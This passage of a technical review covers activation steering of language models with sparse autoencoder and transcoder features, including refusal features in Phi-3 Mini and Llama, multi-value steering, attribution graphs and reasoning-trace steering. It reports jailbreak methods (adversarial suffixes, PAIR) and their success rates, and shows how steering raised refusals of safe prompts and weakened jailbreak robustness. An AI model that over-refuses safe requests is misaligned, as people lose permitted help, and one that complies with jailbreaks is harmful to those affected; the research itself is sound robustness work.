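Overlap also matters less if two features never occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines the interference between two features as the average of $(d_i \cdot d_j)\, f_i(x)\, f_j(x)$, which is zero if they are never active together. Steering can create interference between such features, because clamping a feature at every token activates it alongside features it normally never occurs with.

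### Correcting for overlap

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, extend the formula to several directions at once. If $G$ is the table of all their cosines, steering with coefficients $\alpha_k$ moves the activation along direction $j$ by

$$\sum_k G_{jk}\, \alpha_k$$

Setting the coefficients to $G^{-1}w$ moves the activation by chosen amounts $w$ along the feature directions, where $G$ is the matrix of cosines between those directions, each of unit length. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, moving by 1 along the first and 0 along the second requires coefficients of 1.96 and −1.37. The combined push has a length of 1.4, which would rise to 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9. Correcting for greater overlap therefore uses up more of the range of push sizes in which steering is useful.

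Pan and colleagues tested the correction on Llama 3.2 3B with averaged vectors rather than SAE features. The vectors were meant to make answers about climate policy emphasise one of four values, such as social justice. Judges compared each steered answer with an unsteered one, so 50% means no change in emphasis.

| Coefficients | More emphasis on the target value | More emphasis on the other values |
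|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% |

The correction made steering more specific, but the other values started at 50% and fell below it with the correction, lower than the vectors' geometry implies in both cases. Vectors of this kind had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with each other in a related Llama model, so uncorrected steering should have raised the other values well above 50%, and the correction should have brought them back to 50%. Position along a direction evidently doesn't predict well what readers find in the text.

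### What later layers add

The cosine describes the steered layer only. For features in later layers, Duan uses the first-order effect. Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the activation of a later feature $j$ when the activation at the steered layer is $x$. For a small coefficient,

$$\phi_j(x + \alpha d_i) - \phi_j(x) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(x) \cdot d_i$$

The gradient replaces the decoder direction $d_j$ and depends on the prompt and on everything between the two layers, so a steering change can activate a later feature whose decoder direction is perpendicular to that change. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) adds that two features can jointly activate a third even when each has a low cosine similarity with it, so a table of cosine similarities would miss both cases.

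Cosine similarities are more useful between neighbouring layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature in layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B that has near-copies in adjacent layers. Adding its decoder direction a few layers earlier steered the model about as well as adding it at layer 28, because the residual stream carries the vector forward. The features in more distant layers that influence it point in different directions and act on it through more complex computation.

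### Refusal features in Phi-3 Mini

The harm from off-target effects is clearest in an early attempt to make a model safer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. One feature in layer 6 stood out, and for their main tests they clamped it to 10 and to 12, adding the SAE's error back each time.

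| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
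| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature at 10 raised refusals on WildGuard by 32 points for unsafe prompts and by 35 points for safe ones. The feature made the model refuse more in general, without making it better at recognising harm. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by another 5 points but lowered the mathematics score by 34 points.

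The steered model scored lower on the three knowledge and reasoning tests because it gave more wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in these tests, and on MMLU the model chose option C far more often than any other. The SAE alone doesn't explain the lower scores, since passing activations through it without steering lowered the MMLU score by about 2 points and slightly raised the mathematics score.

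Amplifying a feature unrelated to safety, one for Western philosophy, could lower the scores even more, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This control rules out a simple trade-off between safety and ability. A comparison with random directions would be needed to show whether the damage comes from these particular features or from any change of the same size.

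### Gains and losses have different curves

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, again in layer 6, and measured more settings. These are the results for the better of two refusal features:

| Clamped to | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
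| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

The rate of the intended effect rises almost linearly up to a clamp of about 2.5, by roughly 8 points per unit, and then levels off. The drop in MMLU accuracy accelerates, from 1.1 points at a clamp of 1 to 4.6 at 2 and 27.9 at 4. The fourfold rise between 1 and 2 is consistent with damage growing as the square of the coefficient, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for the loss of a simplified model. Accuracy is a different measure from loss, so the agreement may be partly luck.

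Mathematics scores rose slightly at a clamp of 1 and collapsed between 2 and 3. Long written solutions are easier to disrupt than MMLU's one-letter answers. At a clamp of 1, the feature had a modest benefit and did almost no measured harm. The large losses in Phi-3 Mini therefore came partly from the decision to steer for nearly complete refusal.

How much steering is needed also depends on the type of attack. One kind appends a string of odd-looking characters, optimised to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". Clamping two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 reduced the success rate of such attacks from 54% to 13%, while the model lost 3 points on MMLU and improved slightly in mathematics. Against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, clamping the main feature to 4 only reduced the success rate from 91% to 87%. The rate fell to 41% at 10 and to 10% at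 12, but at 12 the model had lost much of its ability.

Steering only when necessary partly avoids this choice. O'Brien and colleagues also used a classifier to flag prompts that looked unsafe, and steered the model only on those. Refusals of unsafe prompts on WildGuard rose by 28 points, compared with 38 under constant steering, because the classifier missed some unsafe prompts.

### Choosing a vector by its effects

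Instead of accepting whatever a decoder direction does, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measure what many directions do and construct a better one. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, works as follows for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. Take 50,000 decoder directions from a large SAE and scale each so that adding it raises the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.5.
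2. Let the model write short texts with each direction added.
3. Run the finished texts back through the model as far as layer 12, and encode the activations with a smaller SAE of 16,384 features.
4. Average each feature's activation over all tokens and subtract its average in unsteered texts. This gives a vector $y$ with one effect per feature.
5. Fit a linear map from the unit direction $v$ to its effects, $\hat{y} = vM + b$.
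6. To target feature $j$, take column $M_j$ of the matrix and subtract a correction for the average effect of steering:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

The effects in step 4 are features of the text that the model wrote, so they include what the later layers did only where it affected that text.

These measurements often show that adding a feature promotes something other than what the feature is active on. One feature is active on month names that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and adding it makes the model write the digits of a year. Similarity of direction was a poor guide to these effects. In an early experiment on another Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues collected wedding-related features by hand. When they searched for related features by cosine similarity, they found parents and siblings, while searching by similar effects turned up invitations, venues,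 ceremonies and in-laws.

One study compared three kinds of vector on nine topics. A judge model rated each text on how well it covered the topic and how coherent it was. The score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two ratings at the best steering strength.

| Vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Averaged examples | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.36 | 0.34 |

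In the smaller model, the targeted vector was best on seven topics. For London it scored 0.54, while the decoder direction scored 0.006 and never produced a mention of the city. Part of the advantage may come from the correction term, which by itself raised coherence ratings above those of unsteered text. Chalnev and colleagues suspect this could be a quirk of the judge, since the term also fills the text with proper nouns.

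### Does its success imply linearity?

A linear map that produces good steering vectors is weaker evidence that steering is linear than it seems, because the map relates effects to the direction of a change, not to its size. Each direction in the data appears at only one strength, set by the rise in loss, so the fit contains no information about what half or double that strength would do. When Chalnev and colleagues varied the strength of the finished vectors, the ratings followed different curves for different topics. The rating for London kept rising to above 0.9, while the rating for weddings peaked at about 0.75 and then fell.

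Linearity in direction isn't established either. Using column $M_j$ requires only that directions closer to it tend to raise feature $j$ more, which can be true of a very non-linear system. A more demanding use of $M$ is to invert it, solving for the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising feature $j$ and changing nothing else. If effects added up across directions and $M$ were accurate, this vector should work best, but it scored 0.12 on average, slightly below the plain decoder direction.

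Inverting a matrix magnifies any errors in its entries, so the failure doesn't prove non-linearity. Chalnev and colleagues explain the simpler vector's success differently. Directions with many side effects raise the loss quickly, so step 1 gives them a small scale and they show small effects on feature $j$. The column $M_j$ therefore favours directions with few side effects, although the formula has no term for side effects.

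### Predicting side effects before steering

Chalnev and colleagues had to generate text for tens of thousands of vectors. In June 2026, Duan tried to forecast off-target effects from statistics that need no steering at all, such as how crowded a feature's direction is, how often it is active together with others, and how strongly it points at output tokens. Duan measured 300 features in each of four models by adding 1 times the decoder direction at the last token. Two quantities describe the result:

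- Stability is the average absolute cosine between the change in logits on each text and the average change. It is 1 if the feature always moves the output along the same line.
- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in logits.

Duan then trained a regression on some features, used it to pick out "clean" and "messy" features from the rest, and steered both groups on new texts.

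| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The forecast worked on both measures only in GPT-2. It improved stability in Pythia and collateral in Llama, by about a quarter. In Gemma it reduced collateral by 4%, and stability was worse, but by no more than chance could explain. The most informative statistic changed from model to model, so a rule learned on one model can't simply be applied to another.

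Low stability in the two larger models is arguably the more important result. At a stability of about 0.2, a feature's effects on different texts barely share a direction, which agrees with the diffuse effects that Hoang and colleagues found by ablation. Low stability also limits how good any forecast can be, since even the features predicted to be clean had inconsistent effects.

In GPT-2, crowded features tended to have more collateral, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In most of the models Khan and colleagues tested, crowded features also need smaller coefficients. If the same is true in GPT-2, the features that need the smallest coefficients would also tend to have the most collateral. However, Duan's steering changes were very small compared with those that alter whole answers. When Duan doubled the coefficient in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral weakened, but the advantage in stability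 held.

### General, control and robust specificity

A steering method can preserve one kind of behaviour while damaging another. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé therefore divide specificity, the absence of off-target effects, into three kinds. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means behaviours closely related to the target stay intact. Robust specificity means those related behaviours also stay intact under unusual conditions, such as an attack.

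Their example is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, like how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve is refusing requests that really are harmful. They tested five methods on four models, leaving out SAE features because of their mixed record. One method removes from the steering vector any component along the direction for justified refusal. With Llama 3.1 8B it had these effects:

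| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but suspicious requests answered | 43% | 100% |
| MMLU | 55% | 54% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 30% |

A jailbreak is text added to a request to get around a model's training. Steering reduced safety under jailbreaks by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model, although safety on plain harmful requests mostly did not fall. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests, and steering then pushes the model to comply with both kinds of request.

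The contrast results partly from the method, because the steering strength was chosen to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. This tuned for control specificity but not for robustness. Still, anyone who used those two ordinary checks would have missed the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, found that steering with a refusal feature made the model more resistant to attacks but failed on both general specificity, because test scores fell, and control specificity, because the model refused safe prompts. Passing or failing one kind of test therefore doesn't predict the results of the others.

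### Do the effects of two features add up?

If later layers were linear, steering two features together would change the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. Even then, the length of the combined change would depend on the angle between the two vectors. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. At equal strength, the first pair adds up to a vector 1.05 times as long as either one alone, and the second pair to one 1.71 times as long. For the same reason, steering three Qwen features at once could be compared fairly with steering one only if the total changes had the same length.

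O'Brien and colleagues clamped their main refusal feature and a second feature to 12, separately and together, so the combined effect can be compared with the sum of the separate effects on different scales. The last two columns give the predicted results of clamping both features, calculated by adding the separate changes in percentage points or in log-odds.

| Outcome | Neither | Second | Main | Both | Sum in points | Sum in log-odds |
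|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 79.1% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 116.8% | 98.5% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 19.5% | 68.4% | 90.3% | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 34.4% | 45.6% | 69.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 76.9% | 35.6% | 8.3% | 29.9% | 28.0% |

For refusals, adding log-odds is more accurate than adding percentage points every time, and on WildGuard it is within about 1 point of the measured rate. Adding percentage points predicts an impossible 117% in the first row. In mathematics, both methods greatly overestimate the score. The second feature lowers it by only 6 points by itself, but by 27 points when the main feature is already on. These results cover one pair of features at one strength, and the rates are averages over prompts, so the close match for refusals is suggestive at most.

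### Sixteen features and 1,024 combinations

In October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala published a larger test in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They used sixteen features, each in a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that CorrSteer had selected for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the published coefficients, which range from 0.34 to 1.12. Switching each feature on or off gives 65,536 combinations. They drew 1,024 of these at random and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions for each.

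They fitted two formulas to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half. The first gives each feature one fixed effect and adds the effects up:

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

where $S$ is the set of features switched on. The second adds a term $\theta_{ij}$ for each of the 120 pairs.

| Formula | Variance in accuracy explained | Rank correlation with actual accuracy |
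|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 36% | 0.59 |
| Single effects and pairs | 61% | 0.78 |

A sum of single effects thus gives a rough idea of which combinations are better, but leaves almost two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Ma and colleagues estimated the effects from the combinations themselves, so each $\theta_i$ is a feature's average effect when other features are adjusted too. The usual practice of testing each feature alone and adding the results could be less accurate.

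Single effects explained 78% of the variance in engineering but only 8% in chemistry and 9% in physics. Adding the pair terms raised the share explained to 44% in chemistry but lowered it from 23% to 7% in law. With 100 questions per subject, one changed answer shifts accuracy by one percentage point, and a formula with 137 constants can easily fit such chance differences.

Measuring accuracy also exaggerates the interaction between features. Suppose the correct answer trails the model's top answer by 1.5 in log-odds, and adjusting either of two features closes the gap by 1. Adjusting one feature leaves the answer unchanged, but adjusting both corrects it. The change in accuracy is then entirely due to interaction, even though the changes in log-odds are additive. Measuring log-odds for the same 1,024 combinations would show how much of the unexplained variance comes from this effect.

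In other experiments, Ma and colleagues removed subsets of the sixteen most active features at a single layer and measured logits or differences between logits. Across six tasks and three models, the effects of single features typically left 2 to 8% of the variance unexplained. Halving the size of the removals made the effects more additive in eight of nine cases, as one would expect if the network is closest to linear for small changes. These experiments removed natural activity at one layer, while the steering test added to it at sixteen. Because the experiments differ from the steering test in several ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

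The unexplained share also depends on the number of features. In a smaller run of the steering test, it was 26% with six features, 50% with eight and 79% with twenty, though it did not rise steadily. The exact figures are uncertain, since the share with sixteen features was 78% in this run and 64% in the main test. Six features form 15 pairs and twenty form 190, so there are many more chances for one feature to change another's effect.

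## Changing the hidden steps of an answer

A feature can represent something that never appears in the text, such as an intermediate result the model needs for its answer. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model might first identify the state as Texas. An active Texas feature doesn't prove that the model uses this step, because networks also carry information they never use. Changing the feature is a better test. If the answer depends on Texas, weakening the Texas feature should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing it with a California feature should produce "Sacramento".

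### From a basketball player to a state capital

Templeton and colleagues tried the weakening test on Claude 3 Sonnet using the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento. They looked for middle-layer features that raised the logit of "Sacramento" relative to that of "Albany", the capital the model would otherwise most likely have named.

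They measured each feature's effect by ablating it at one token, which requires a separate run for every feature and token. They also estimated the same effect to first order by attribution, which uses a single gradient of the logit difference.

The features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers had both the highest attribution and the largest ablation effects. These five features were not especially active on the prompt, where the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Across all active features in the case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

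A second prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The California feature therefore seems to matter only when the question requires the state. Templeton and colleagues call the capital example somewhat cherry-picked. Comparing "Sacramento" with a different word could highlight features for trivia questions or geography in general. For some other prompts, they found no interesting intermediate steps at this layer.

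### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE at one layer can show that a feature affects the answer, but not which later features it acts through. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that use transcoders to trace these connections. A transcoder is a sparse network like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features represent steps of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

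Steering a cross-layer feature usually changes several layers at once, so the steering strength is not a single distance in the residual stream. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined open transcoders for two small models and found that features unlike any of the model's own neurons generally have over 80% of their decoder's length in later layers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they copy the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors and add back the transcoder's errors, which makes the outputs match exactly. With those parts frozen, features affect each other linearly. Before its threshold is applied, the measurement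 of a later feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The sum also includes terms for the prompt's tokens and the transcoder's errors. An attribution graph shows each term as an arrow.

A graph can still misstate how the real model works, because the replacement model it describes can reach the same output by different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This is partly because a cross-layer transcoder can merge a chain of steps. For a question about Copenhagen, a single-layer transcoder showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across several layers, while the cross-layer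 version showed only one early step. Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to one word rather than another.

They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by steering the real model. These tests are partly circular too. The method fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the graph's direct effects appear there, and the experimenters usually chose the layer that gave the largest effect. The model's final output is better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee it.

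### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the graph for the prompt about the state containing Dallas, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". They also found signs that the model used a shortcut alongside these two steps.

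They first suppressed groups of related features by clamping them to negative multiples of their normal activations. The model named other state capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, and gave answers that weren't capitals when the features that promote saying a capital were suppressed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that answer. Features for places other than US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit about states.

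The California features in this swap may simply promote words associated with California. An arithmetic example is harder to explain that way. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus 36. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, and most of its influence passed through later features for the sum.

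The published cases are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the state-capital circuit seems to extend beyond Claude. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that Gemma 2 2B's circuits for such questions resemble Claude's.

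### When the answer switches

Changing a hidden step often requires setting a feature to a value larger in magnitude than its natural activation. Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete the acronym NDAG for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Setting the feature for saying an A in the right position to −1 times its natural activation had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times had a visible one. They suspect that such interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, one feature represented the A, while six represented the D.

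Lindsey and colleagues came closest to measuring a response curve for a hidden step in Claude. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the features for antonyms, and injected features for synonyms from an English prompt. In all three languages, a synonym became more likely than an antonym when the synonym features were injected at about four times their natural activation. At six times, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time.

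A crossover can look like a sudden change even if the underlying shift is steady. Suppose the antonym starts 8 ahead of the synonym in log-odds, no other word competes, and each unit of strength shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the synonym. The synonym's probability is then 12% at a strength of 3, 50% at 4 and 88% at 5. The model's answer switches once, at 4, if it always writes the most probable word, but the share of synonyms rises smoothly if it samples. These numbers are invented to match the reported crossover, which gives only one point on the real curve.

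Hidden steps also add places where the curve can bend. In an attribution graph, a feature for saying "Sacramento" stays at zero until the California features raise $h_t$ above its threshold. A weaker injection has no effect along that path, so the log-odds could stay flat at first and then rise. Large strengths could therefore be needed because of thresholds or because the intervention leaves out some features. Plotting the log-odds at many strengths would help distinguish these explanations, because missing features alone would make the line shallower without a flat start.

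The answer also doesn't have to pass through values in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 made it confidently answer 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. When there are several possible answers, the output could also switch more than once. A swap that suppressed Texas strongly but activated California only weakly might produce a third state's capital.

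### Steering a planned rhyme

A hidden step can also concern a word the model will write later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the last word only when the experimenters steered at the newline token. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed the words before the rhyme to suit "habit".

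They then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The new lines often made sense but lost the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line written with the "rabbit" injection ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Claude doesn't always plan or the transcoder failed to capture some plans.

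### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because the next word is "accountant". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying those features by 5 made it more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the more common one. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so the planned word influences the article partly through further hidden steps.

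For couplets, the researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at 7 times their activation. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the best of them rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. But the steered models produced the new rhyme just as often when given the original second line up to its last word as when they wrote the whole line, so the words they chose did not make the rhyme easier to reach. They seem to carry the sound forward without building the line around it, unlike Claude, which built its line around "rabbit".

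Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found even less planning in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the newline changed the next word but not the rhyme. When Gemma 2 2B wrote a whole line after a steered newline, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." To check whether the transcoder was the cause, Jacopin replaced the newline's entire residual stream with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

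These results are compatible with the finding in Claude, a much larger model, because Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size. But they show that the location of an effect needs careful interpretation. In Jacopin's main experiments, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, and steering worked almost only at the last token. Steering random features also had the most effect there, though far less than steering rhyme features. The rhyme features were inactive at that token before steering, so the intervention promoted the next word directly rather than editing an existing plan.

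Jacopin also tested eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. Some curves rose and levelled off, some rose and fell, and one declined from the start. In five of the seven combinations, the injected word never reached a probability of 1%. For the other two, an earlier run at a strength of 10 provides a third point on the curve:

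| Strength | Gemma 2 2B, probability | Gemma 2 2B, log-odds | Llama 3.2 1B, probability | Llama 3.2 1B, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000005% | −16.9 | 0.0001% | −13.7 |
| 10 | 45.7% | −0.2 | 77.7% | 1.2 |
| 25 | 48.2% | −0.1 | 85.3% | 1.8 |

Raising the strength from 0 to 10 increased the log-odds by about 15 in Llama and 17 in Gemma, while raising it from 10 to 25 added only 0.5 and 0.1. In Llama, the injected word became the most probable choice at a strength below 10, and further increases had little effect.

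## Steering written reasoning

Besides taking hidden steps that never appear in the text, many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Developers train reasoning models, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write long traces in which the model tries an approach, expresses doubt about it and starts again. Steering such a model can change the trace's length, style and strategy, and whether the final answer is correct. These can change independently, so a longer trace or more expressions of doubt doesn't imply a better answer. Most experiments tested each feature at only one strength, so they don't show how the effect varies with strength.

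### A delayed start and a reversal in DeepSeek R1

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the first public SAEs for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only when it began after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

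More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in training that R1 in effect treats them as part of the prompt. Attention sinks, which are tokens with far larger activations than normal, provide some evidence for this. They usually occur at the very start of a response, but in R1 they also occurred near the end of the opening phrase.

Goodfire also found that, with some features, increasing the strength first produced the intended behaviour, then returned R1 to its ordinary behaviour, and made the text incoherent only at still higher strengths. Its example is a feature for answering quickly, which it tried at strengths up to 10 on the question "What is the meaning of life?" In other models, Goodfire had seen oversteering lead to fixation on the concept and then to incoherence, without the model returning to ordinary behaviour in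 between.

This reversal is harder to explain than the switches between tasks in Hewitt's experiments. If the log-odds of the steered behaviour against the ordinary one changed linearly with steering strength, they could cross zero only once, and the ordinary behaviour could not return. A final normalisation step can't explain the return either, because it divides the log-odds by a positive number and so can't change their sign. Either the later layers respond non-linearly, or the model's own text restores the ordinary behaviour, as when Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off a derailed answer and started again.

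Goodfire hypothesises that R1 implicitly detects when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects for this, perhaps because its training rewarded backtracking. However, R1 was also much larger than any other model with public SAEs, so its size could explain the reversal instead. Goodfire has not systematically studied how often the reversal occurs or what causes it.

### Longer traces and better answers

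Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, measured trace length and accuracy together. They used R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and trained an SAE with 65,536 features on its layer 19. To find features related to reasoning, they compared R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions and chose ten words that R1 uses much more often, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They then gave each feature a ReasonScore:

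$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\, H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{N}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{N}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{N}$ is its average everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. About 200 features scored above the cutoff, and Galichin and colleagues judged by hand that 46 of them represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

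The researchers steered by adding a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, the same unit Anthropic used. In a trial of ten features at strengths from 1 to 8, strengths of 1 to 3 worked best, and the researchers used 2 from then on. At that strength, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by at least half a percentage point. Another 29 made little difference, and 8 lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points.

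They then tested the nine best features and one feature that shortened the traces. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the change in average trace length in brackets. AIME is a contest for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The model answered each question four times, and its majority answer was scored. Without steering, it scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond.

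| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−10.5%) | −0.2 (−12.8%) | −3.5 (−15.2%) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+18.5%) | +2.2 (+5.1%) | +2.0 (+7.6%) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+13.7%) | +0.8 (+20.5%) | +1.0 (+13.9%) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−3.2%) | +1.8 (−7.7%) | +3.0 (−5.1%) |

The abstract reports a 2.2% performance gain and 20.5% longer traces, but these figures come from different features. Steering with feature 4395 raised the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points and lengthened traces by about 5%, while feature 16778 lengthened them by 20.5% and raised the score by 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME and shortened traces on all three tests, so trace length is a poor guide to correctness in these data.

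The gains are uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 13.4 points is four more correct answers. Galichin and colleagues chose the nine features for their accuracy on MATH-500, which inflates the gains on that test. Six of the seven features in their published results improved all three scores, but the researchers compared every feature with the same unsteered run. If that run scored low by chance, all the features would look good.

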